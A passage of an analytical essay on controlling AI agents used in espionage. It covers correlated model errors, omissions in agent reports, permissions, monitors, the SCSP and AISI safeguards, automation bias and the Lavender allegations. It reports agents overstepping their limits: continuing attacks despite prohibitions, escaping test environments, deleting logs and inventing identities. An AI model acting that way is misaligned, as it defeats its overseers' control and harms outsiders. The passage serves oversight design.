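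Choosing a checker from another company helped very little, and the accuracy of each model mattered more than its origin. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9 per cent of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same family. With a second method of reading the models, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

An easy test can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. An operator asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one. But the test can't detect the error if both models consistently answer that 61 is larger.

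Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. This figure measures something different from the 60 per cent miss rate in the example above. More accurate models had errors that coincided more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may catch one another's remaining mistakes less often.

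Adding more models to a panel doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is roughly *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Human annotators were more independent, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli counted any departure from the majority answer of 100 people as an error, but some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the answers counted as errors were not always plainly false.

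*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Forecasts, which are closer to what intelligence analysts write, show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

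The overlap is not total, however. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model it tested failed on the same 5.2 per cent of questions in a mathematics test, but that there was no question they all got wrong among the 130 in a graduate-level science test. For 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, too, at least one model was right. But it is hard to know which model to believe. If a second model disagrees with the writer, someone has good reason to look at the evidence, but agreement is only weak reassurance.

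Evidence such as a log is more useful than another model's opinion for checking what an agent reports. In the Norvik case, the log recorded that the register had failed to load, and that record doesn't depend on whether any model finds the agent's claim plausible.

### What the agent leaves out

All these methods start from something the agent wrote. Graves argues that an agent can also distort analysis by how it selects, ranks and omits material before an analyst has seen any evidence. She compares this with Israeli intelligence before the October 1973 war. Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but its analysts gave them too little weight because they assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority.

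Suppose the agent finds 40 records about Maric. It reports a late payment, a quarrel with her manager and a newly updated CV, and concludes that she might welcome an offer. It leaves out her promotion and pay rise last month. All three claims are true and reliably sourced, and they support the conclusion reasonably well. The conclusion no longer follows once the reader knows about the promotion, but nothing in the report would lead anyone to look for one.

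Every report leaves things out, and one that listed everything would be useless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports referred to only about one action in eleven. Omissions distort a report only if the missing material would have changed the conclusion, and nobody can judge that without seeing some of it.

The US standards recognise the problem, but a report can follow them without revealing it. ODNI's Directive 203 tells analysts to use all relevant information and consider contrary evidence, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* leaves analytic bias to that directive. But ODNI's Directive 206 discourages exhaustive lists of sources and forbids supplementary citations whose only purpose is to show how widely the analyst searched. This keeps reports readable, but it means the operator must keep a separate record of what the agent found and discarded.

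One reply to Graves is to repeat the search independently and compare the results. Suppose one search finds 30 relevant records and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second search found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the relevant records, there are about 40 in total (24/0.6). The two searches found 36 between them, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

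The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same records. If another 20 records are in a local newspaper that neither search engine covers, the calculation still gives 40 when the true total is 60. Two runs of the same model with the same search engine are likely to find mostly the same records, which makes them look complete even if they aren't. A better second search would use another language or database, and the agent running it would not be told the first agent's conclusion. Every extra search also gives outsiders another chance to notice the service's interest in Norvik.

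A person can also read a random sample of what the agent discarded. If the agent discarded 2,000 records and 20 of them matter, a sample of 100 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about 96 per cent. If only one record matters, as with Maric's promotion, a sample of 100 has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better at revealing a habit, such as ignoring everything that isn't in English, than at finding a single decisive document, and it can't reveal anything the agent never retrieved.

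An operator could instead plant an important document in the material and check whether it appears in the report. Smyth and colleagues did this with defects hidden in their files. They first confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files would report each defect, so a later omission could not be explained just by the defect being too hard to recognise. This method measures omission directly, but only for the kinds of item that someone thought to plant.

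When a single record could decide the question, the most promising approach may be to give a second analyst or agent everything the first one retrieved and ask for the best case against its conclusion. Someone trying to show that Maric is content at Norvik, for example, would look for a promotion. This is close to the existing requirement for alternative explanations in ODNI's Directive 203. The approach depends on choosing the right alternative, and a determined advocate can make a weak case look stronger than it is.

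Officials can't run these checks later unless the operator has kept the material the agent discarded. Graves points out that if officials learned after six months that an agent had distorted its analysis, they would need to know which judgements to reopen. The one-year rule in ODNI's Directive 206 would preserve sources that the agent cited and that could change. If officials had only those sources, they could recheck every claim in the old profile of Maric and still not learn about her promotion.

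## Limiting what an agent may do

Checking an agent's report comes too late if the agent has already written to someone, so an operator also needs to limit what the agent can do. People use the word "authorisation" for three different things, and an agent needs all three. Legal authority means the law allows a service to take a step, often only after a particular official has approved it. An instruction is a superior's order to take the step. Technical permission means the computer system lets the agent take it, for example because the agent has a working password.

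### Permission without authority

Suppose an intelligence service is interested in Lena Maric, the buyer at the shipbuilder Norvik, and has connected its agent to an email account. The agent could have some kinds of authorisation but not others.

| What happens | Legal authority | Instruction | Technical permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer asks only for a profile, but the agent emails Maric | No | No | Yes |
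| The officer orders the email before the responsible official has approved it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The official has approved the email and the officer wants to wait a week, but the agent sends it now | Yes | No | Yes |
| The official has approved the email and the officer orders it, but the account has expired | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the agent should report the problem and wait. Somebody may have closed the account on purpose, and looking for another one would override that decision.

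Computer systems usually check only whether an action is technically permitted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand), describes an agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to them, although the insider has no authority to order this.

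In another of its examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's wide access to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call a trusted program misused in this way a "confused deputy". The same problem could arise in an intelligence service without an attacker, if an analyst who is allowed to read about Maric but not contact her gives the job to an agent that can do both. To prevent this, the system has to check the permissions of both the agent and the person making the request.

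In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

### One approach to one person

Seven controls cover most of what an operator can do about these problems.

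| Control | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| A list of targets, each confirmed by more than a name | Misidentification |
| Narrow credentials that expire | Scope creep |
| Restricted network access | Scope creep and exposure |
| Separate permission to read and to contact | Scope creep and exposure |
| A duty to stop and ask when identity or scope is unclear | Misidentification and scope creep |
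| Live monitoring | Scope creep and exposure |
| Complete logs | Fabricated reporting |

Suppose a senior official has approved a single email to Maric, and the service sends the proposal through all seven.

Maric's entry on the target list includes her date of birth and the work address that Norvik publishes, to distinguish her from the nurse of the same name. If whoever compiled the list copied the nurse's details instead, the other controls will mostly enforce the mistake, because the agent will have valid permission to write to the wrong woman. The list can also go out of date. If Maric leaves Norvik, her successor may read whatever arrives at her old address.

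The agent then needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access to the account. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting these to the access that a task needs and letting them expire when the task ends. In this case, the key might allow the agent to send one message to one address, without restricting what it writes. If the official withdraws approval, the agent keeps its access until the key expires. For a withdrawal at a random moment, that takes 12 hours on average if the system renews the key every day, and 45 days if the key lasts 90 days. The system can remove this delay by checking the approval again at every request.

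Restricting the network means blocking every outside address the task doesn't require. This should keep the agent away from the nurse's former colleagues, unless somebody has left a connection open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's exercises. Network restrictions also can't separate two activities on the same website. An agent allowed to read Maric's profile on a professional networking site can also reach the page for sending her messages.

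A service can deal with that by splitting the work. The Five Eyes guidance suggests distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" (the part that acts). One agent would read about Maric and draft the email, while a separate program would control the email account and send only what an official had approved. A digital signature, a code calculated from the exact text and recipient, would no longer match if the agent changed either after approval.

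However, reading and contact overlap. Some websites notify people when someone views their page, and the agents that looked for Canadian divorce records attempted their attack through queries that should have been ordinary. The signature also covers only the first email. If Maric replies, either an officer has to sign every answer, or the service has to approve a whole conversation in advance and give up the protection of having an officer sign each message.

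Suppose she replies and mentions that she was born in Ohio. She is probably a US citizen, and different rules may apply. The agent ought to stop and ask, but agents seldom raise such questions unprompted, as Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7 showed. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They can set triggers that software can test, such as two birth years in one profile or a recipient who is not on the list. Those triggers would miss her remark about Ohio unless they also covered statements made in conversation. The agent must also be able to stop; in Anthropic's January incident, faulty software prevented it from doing so.

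A live monitor compares each action with the approved scope. It has to intervene before the agent sends an email, because nobody can take the email back once Maric has read it. Anthropic introduced a monitor that works this way after its incidents. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Maric's case, a monitor might block an offer of money if the approval covered only an introduction.

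It could miss a veiled offer, and it could also block harmless actions. If it wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of them, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 63 per cent of runs of 1,000 harmless actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Operators would then be tempted to loosen it.

Logs show which record led the agent to Maric and whether she replied, but they do not prevent a bad email. The Five Eyes guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A log may still miss what a tool did outside the monitored system, and if several agents share an account, it may not show which of them acted.

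### SCSP's safeguards

SCSP, the research group that published the MARA story, proposes a framework for AI in human espionage that is built around decisions. People would have to make at least four kinds:

- the final selection of a person as a target
- the formal decision to recruit someone
- the tasking of a source to do something high-risk
- any action that carries significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk

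An agent could suggest Maric, but an officer would have to choose her. After that, SCSP would allow the agent to talk to her on its own until the decision to recruit. This leaves a gap, because somebody who has exchanged messages with a foreign service for a week may be in danger even if the service never recruits her.

The last item on the list could cover the first message, but only if somebody judges the risk to be significant. If the agent makes that judgement, the safeguard depends on the agent it is meant to limit. A service could avoid this by requiring a person to approve every first contact.

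SCSP also wants a directive that prohibits using AI to recruit certain categories of people without explicit higher authorisation. It gives US persons and allied officials as examples, so a service would have to decide which other protected persons to add. The rule works only if somebody establishes the target's nationality and employer before the approach.

Each operation would have a "Responsible Officer", such as the head of the CIA station using the AI agent, who would answer for whatever the agent did. A digital counterintelligence officer would advise on whether a rival service might detect, deceive or exploit the operation. No agent could complete a recruitment unless both a senior officer and this specialist agreed. In the story, the specialist might have questioned the approach to ALMOND after learning that an adversary's AI could be shaping ALMOND's online presence.

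SCSP argues that this continues present practice, since junior case officers already need approval from senior ones, who weigh the likely gain against the risks. It would also prevent a service from blaming a mistake on the software. But an officer who is responsible for a mistake may still not notice it in time, and SCSP expects one case officer to oversee dozens of AI-run relationships.

SCSP would log every message, recommendation and action, and suggests that the agent add a short reason for each message. An inspector can use the log to see what the agent sent, but should not assume that the stated reason is why it acted, because the same model wrote that reason.

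Other proposals include surprise inspections, test attacks by outside experts (perhaps every six months), and a legal review of the deceptions an agent may use. For example, the law may forbid impersonating certain officials. All of these are recommendations, and it is not publicly known whether any agency has adopted them.

### What AISI changed

AISI, the British institute whose agents attacked a software project in July, drew three lessons from the incident, the first two about internet access and monitoring. Its other tests already had fine-grained network controls, and it is building them into its hacking exercises too. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The second lesson is the need for monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, which AISI lacked in July.

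The third lesson is about test design. AISI now recommends assuming that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limiting beforehand the harm it could do. It says containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries". AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and has a permitted solution.

| Problem | SCSP's proposals | AISI's changes |
|---|---|---|
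| Choosing the right person | An officer makes the final selection | None, because its tests should involve no outsiders |
| Reaching people outside the task | Approval for risky actions; secure networks with controlled contact points | Fine-grained network controls; internet access only if justified |
| Noticing a problem in time | A console that alerts officers and lets them take over | Monitoring that can block actions |
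| A badly designed task | Legal review and attacks by outside experts | Checks that the task is solvable as intended |
| Finding out what went wrong | Full logs, inspections and a named officer | An audit of past tests |

The two lists complement each other. AISI's network controls could stop an agent from writing to one of Maric's colleagues even if the agent did not ask first, but they could not determine whether Maric was the right person to approach. SCSP puts a person in charge of that decision.

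An intelligence service would also find AISI's first change harder to copy. A testing body can cut off the internet for many exercises, but an agent whose job is to talk to strangers needs some way to reach them. The service could more easily adopt the check that a task has a permitted solution. An officer who asks for a ministry's unpublished plans but allows only public web pages has probably set an impossible task, and should either seek approval for another method or tell the agent that "not found" is an acceptable answer.

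### Technical limits and written instructions

A written instruction works only if the agent follows it, while a technical limit is supposed to hold whatever the agent decides. The incidents of 2026 mostly support relying on technical limits, although none was a controlled comparison of the same agent doing the same task under each.

Instructions help. In Anthropic's reruns, a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 every time. But in AISI's reruns, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit prohibition, and Anthropic's reminder about scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. A reliable technical limit would not weaken as the conversation grew longer.

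Ordinary access control also worked in AISI's worst case. The agent could propose a change to the GitHub project but needed the maintainer's approval to add it, so his refusal kept the malicious code out. However, he was the only obstacle, and the permission rule could not protect him from the agent's invented identities.

Technical limits also fail, most often because someone has configured them incorrectly. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though without compromising any outside system. It found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its standard test environment to reach forbidden outside resources. A correctly configured boundary can still have an undiscovered flaw, like the one OpenAI's models used to escape a sealed environment in July.

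Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to combine isolation, explicit boundaries in the prompt and live monitoring. Suppose an agent ignores a prohibition in 12 per cent of runs, the share in AISI's 25 reruns, and somebody leaves the network open in 1 per cent. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.12 per cent of runs. If the network tends to be open in the same runs where the agent ignores the prohibition, the figure could be as high as 1 per cent. That might happen if one person misunderstood the task and wrote both the prompt and the network rules.

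Software can exactly enforce a limit such as "send nothing to this address", but no password or network rule can enforce "do not exploit her grief". SCSP worries about this kind of manipulation because an agent might calculate that a personal tragedy offers the quickest way to recruit someone. A service that wants to forbid it has to rely on instructions, the model's training and whoever or whatever reads the messages. When software can check a limit exactly, a technical block is safer, though a written instruction is still useful because it tells the agent why its request failed.

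### Official rules in late 2026

None of the main public documents appears to set rules specifically for AI agents that approach people, although Britain's rules on human sources cover part of the problem.

| Document | Status | Bearing on an agent that approaches people |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum NSPM-11 | Presidential directive to US agencies | General duties of control and accountability |
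| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| NIST concept paper | Draft proposal for a project | Identity and access in organisations' computer systems |
| UK code on covert human sources | Authorities must have regard to it | Covers recruiting a person; unclear on software posing as one |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs US national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a 2024 memorandum and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revoked some Biden administration restrictions. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within the law. Agency heads remain accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties.

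The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition suits systems whose mistakes can be reversed. An agent that emailed the wrong Lena Maric might still meet it if the operator noticed afterwards and shut the agent down, even though that would not undo the email.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects operations from a supplier's sudden decision, but it makes controls inside the government more important, because a supplier is less likely to be able to stop an abusive operation, as Anthropic did when it banned the GTG-1002 attackers.

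More detailed rules may exist. The memorandum called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the government met that deadline. The annex could contain unpublished rules on human sources.

The Five Eyes guidance is advice on securing computer systems and doesn't discuss recruiting people. If it were applied literally to espionage, it would rule out most of what MARA does, because a secret approach to a foreign official is sensitive and not low-risk. The US National Security Agency co-wrote the guidance, so American intelligence at least knows the recommendations.

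The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how an organisation should identify its agents, whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the resulting demonstration project as still planned. A good standard could help prove which agent wrote to Maric and under whose account, but it would not cover whether anyone should have written to her.

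In Britain, the Home Office code defines a covert source as a person. *The Powers*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees these methods, describes such a source as an informant or an undercover officer. According to IPCO's 2017 report, the Secretary of State approves the running of sources outside the United Kingdom under a separate law, section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

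Suppose a British authority's AI agent befriends a clerk in Leeds and asks her to report secretly on her colleagues. The clerk would be the source. The code also covers the steps an authority takes to recruit a source, so it should apply even though software wrote the request.

The position is less clear if the agent only draws information out of the clerk herself. A human officer who did this under a false identity would be the source and would normally need an authorisation. Software isn't a person, so one could argue that there is no source and the code doesn't apply. The better reading is probably that the officer in charge has used the software to establish the relationship, because the clerk is equally deceived. The concern in the code is based on the right to form relationships, which covert manipulation can interfere with even if the authority learns nothing private.

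The distinction could also affect liability. British law protects a source from civil claims over unplanned conduct that is incidental to an authorised operation, and a separate authorisation can cover crimes committed in connection with a source's work. Both provisions refer to covert human sources, so they might not protect the operator of an AI agent that guessed the clerk's password.

According to the UK government's *CHIS Use and Conduct Authorisation Process*, a different person must also perform each role in an approval, and officials cannot authorise themselves, so that nobody can grant an improper authorisation without others knowing. An agent could weaken this arrangement without breaking any rule. If it wrote the clerk's profile, the risk assessment and the draft application, the officials who signed would all be relying on its work.

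## Whether human approval makes target selection safe

When an agent has prepared all the paperwork, the official who signs may be the last person able to stop a mistake. The case for relying on that signature has four steps:

1. Choosing whom to recruit can cost lives.
2. Somebody must therefore answer for each choice.
3. A required sign-off gives that person real control over the choice.
4. So an agent may propose targets, provided that a person approves them.

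The claim that lives are at stake is hard to dispute. SCSP calls recruitment a life-and-death decision, and Mulligan writes that if a security service catches a case officer meeting a source, the least severe outcome for the source is prison. Many recruitment approaches presumably have no serious consequences, but an intelligence service can't tell in advance which ones will.

The case for holding somebody accountable is fairly easy to make. SCSP asks who would be responsible if another state executed a source whom an AI system had recruited, and suggests the programmer, the supervising case officer and the agency's director as candidates. Its Responsible Officer would have to explain the death to Congress or an internal review, but could have prevented it only if the power to sign off gave the officer enough control.

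### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, because it thought that requiring a person to be involved was not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him is involved in every shot without deciding whether to fire. Governments began discussing the idea at United Nations meetings in Geneva in 2014, without agreeing on what it required. The US Department of Defense prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

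SCSP borrows the principle for espionage and defines it by two conditions. The system must respond to the moral concerns of the people who design and deploy it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed much the same conditions in 2018.

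A signature makes it easy to trace a decision to a person, but it doesn't show that the person understood the system. For example, an officer could approve an approach to Tomas Havel's son without knowing that the agent matches people mainly by name and address.

An officer who signs off on an agent's list of targets also has only a veto. She can reject people on the list, but she can't choose someone the agent left out, and she may never learn that there were better candidates. The veto works only if she has enough time and evidence to find a mistake and can refuse without damaging her career. SCSP would reserve the final selection of a target for a person, but that is still only a veto if the officer sees just one name and a recommendation.

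### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Few published experiments have tested soldiers or intelligence officers for it, so most of the evidence comes from other professions and from the public.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. The other instruments showed a healthy engine, but the pilots generally shut it down. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. A reviewer who misremembers in the same way could sincerely tell an inspector that she had checked the file and found support for the agent's recommendation.

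Two more recent experiments are closer to choosing targets. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had more than 500 students and online volunteers decide whether briefly shown images marked enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. They had formed their own view first, so asking a reviewer to decide before seeing the agent's advice may not protect her completely. But the participants could not look at the images again, whereas a reviewer can reopen a file.

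Security professionals can also give advice too little weight. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), in which Logg, Minson and Moore compared about 70 people who worked in US national security with about 300 members of the public. Participants made forecasts and could revise them after receiving advice. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the public did, whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Experienced case officers might therefore reject good recommendations as well as accept bad ones.

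Reviewers' knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore leave reviewers with just enough knowledge to trust AI too much.

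Military crews have made fatal mistakes by acting on the output of automated systems. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a hostile missile. The crew had little time and little independent information, so they may have erred less from a bias toward trusting the system than because they had no way to check its classification.

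As agents become more accurate, reviewers could find their remaining mistakes harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If 99 per cent of the names an agent proposes are correct, wrong names are as rare as the tools in the second case, and a reviewer who has approved a long run of correct names may be more likely to miss a wrong one.

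### Lavender

The most detailed allegation that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for air strikes. Lavender was a scoring system, not an AI agent. The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war (Abraham, 2024, *Lavender*).

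Sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that in the first weeks the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them or the reasons for each choice. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. He also said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". His account alone doesn't show how long other officers took.

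The review had previously been much slower. According to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that, according to sources who spoke to The Guardian, several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed off on it. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, superiors demanded more targets. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

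Woodcock and Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), believe the software starts with data on a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else in Gaza resembles them, using phone locations, payments, family ties and other records. In their account, each person receives a score from 1 to 100, and the army sets a threshold above which people become targets. Lowering the threshold immediately produces more targets, but the people added resemble known militants less closely, so they are more likely to be misidentified.

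The officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent. Ynet reports that this figure came from random sampling, and that the result led the army to approve extensive use of Lavender. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. In a population of about 2.2 million, that would be a false positive rate of only about one in 600, which is impressive for software but still produces thousands of mistakes. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error and what the threshold was when they drew the sample.

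A check that the target is male would catch few of these mistakes. It would rule out a woman carrying a militant's phone, but not the militant's brother, a man with the same name or a male civil defence worker with similar movements.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims, telling The Guardian that it used no AI system to identify operatives or predict whether somebody was a terrorist. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

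Part of that denial is compatible with the officers' accounts, because a hurried unit may skip an independent examination that a directive requires. But the two sides contradict each other about whether the software predicted who was a militant. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, concluded that the evidence pointed to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

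Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* presented interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in their account of the film, also titled *NAZA*, that in many cases the intended target was not in the house that the army bombed. This error is separate from misjudging who the target is, and spending longer on his file would not prevent it.

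The film adds weight to the earlier allegations but is not fully independent of them. Abraham made both, and he and Szor had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in articles. All 24 soldiers are anonymous. The IDF rejected the allegations the day after the premiere, saying that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or even whether they had served. It again denied letting AI select targets in a longer rebuttal on 1 October, according to Ben Kimon (2026), *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. What the software did remains in dispute.

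### From air strikes to recruitment

Lavender is a poor guide to the danger of a recruitment error. A strike can kill the wrong man and his family within minutes, whereas a mistaken approach usually harms someone through a third party, such as a security service that discovers the message, and that harm may take months or never happen. The person approached can also decline, ask questions or give a puzzled answer that shows the recruiting service it has the wrong man.

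Under the law of war, an army has to establish that someone belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities before attacking them. An intelligence service looking for a source must instead judge whether someone has access to a secret and might share it. That depends partly on the person's motives and future behaviour, so there may be no correct answer when the reviewer signs off.

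Recruiting a source is also usually less urgent than selecting military targets. An army at war may want thousands of targets in a month, while an intelligence service can justify spending years on one good source in a ministry, so it would have less excuse for approving a recruitment in 20 seconds. But the Israeli officers described pressure from superiors who wanted more targets, and an intelligence service could create the same pressure by judging case officers on how many people they contact. SCSP expects that one officer could oversee dozens of relationships run by AI, which would make a high quota seem achievable.

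Secrecy removes a check on target selection that exists even in war. Journalists and relatives can see a destroyed house and ask why the army chose it. But a clerk who loses her job after a foreign intelligence service messages her may never learn which country it was or that software selected her.

### What a reviewer can learn in 20 minutes

The illustrative search of a million profiles produced 10,089 flags, of which 90 were correct. Reviewing each flag for 20 minutes would take 3,363 hours, or roughly a year's work for two officers. At 20 seconds each, it would take 56 hours, or a week and a half for one officer.

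A reviewer can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. She can look at a photograph, a job title and the agent's score, and might notice an obvious error, such as a naval engineer who is listed as 19 years old. She has no time to open the underlying records, so she is judging the agent's summary. If the agent has neatly merged two people's records, the summary will look complete and consistent.

In twenty minutes, she could open several records, find the two birth years that distinguish Tomas Havel from his son, search a press directory and see whether the claim about a grievance comes from a signed letter or an anonymous post. She probably couldn't find out who wrote the post. She also couldn't tell whether a frustrated researcher would betray his ministry, which may take a case officer months of meetings to judge.

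The table uses invented rates to show what the two reviews might achieve. In it, the quick review rejects half of the wrong flags and keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones, while the slower review rejects 95 per cent of the wrong flags and keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones. The slower review's rates are rather optimistic.

| Time per flag | Total time | Wrong people approved | Correct people approved | Share correct |
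|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 hours | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 20 seconds | 56 hours | 5,000 | 86 | 1.7% |
| 20 minutes | 3,363 hours | 500 | 81 | 14% |

Even the careful review approves six wrong people for every right one. For half of the approved names to be correct, the reviewer would have to reject about 99.2 per cent of the wrong flags while keeping 90 per cent of the right ones. Reviewers can't plausibly be careful enough to make up for a list with so many wrong names, so the service would have to narrow the search before the review begins.

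A sign-off can give real control when the list is short. If an agent proposes ten people in a month, an officer can spend two days on each, question a colleague who knows the ministry and reject all ten. Approval therefore gives control only under some working conditions, and a rule that requires only a signature can be met without them.

### Approval only for hard cases

Some would argue that the workload is a reason for officers to review only the hard cases. If officers are slow and inconsistent, and agents come to make fewer mistakes than they do, requiring approval for every name wastes time and may introduce errors.

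Research on prediction gives the position some support. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts clearly did better in only a small minority of studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI alone did better than the person.

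Machines also don't seek revenge for dead friends. An Israeli soldier quoted in the London Review of Books had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said the machine "did it coldly". According to Arab News, the soldier also said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". That last remark is less reassuring, because hesitation may be useful when someone is about to approve a death.

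The strongest practical argument for limiting human review to hard cases is that reviewers would have more time for each one. If 5 per cent of the 10,089 flags are hard cases, the same 3,363 hours would raise the time for each from 20 minutes to about 6 hours 40 minutes, enough to trace sources and consult a specialist.

An agent that sends only doubtful names to a person has to recognise which cases are hard, and its confidence is an unreliable guide to that. The two Havels would look like an easy case, as would a journalist whose travels closely match a courier's, so the agent would approve both without asking anyone.

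To support this position, a service would need to test agents and experienced officers on the same cases with known answers, including people with similar names and protected persons, and show that the agents made fewer serious mistakes. It would also need to audit a random sample of the cases the agents had classified as easy. If 300 such cases contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent, and at 20 minutes each the audit would take only 100 hours. These checks could work for identity and status, but hardly for motive, because there are no known answers to check against.

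### No selection by agents

Others would bar agents from selecting people at all. An agent could still translate documents or check facts about someone an officer had already chosen, but it could not suggest targets.

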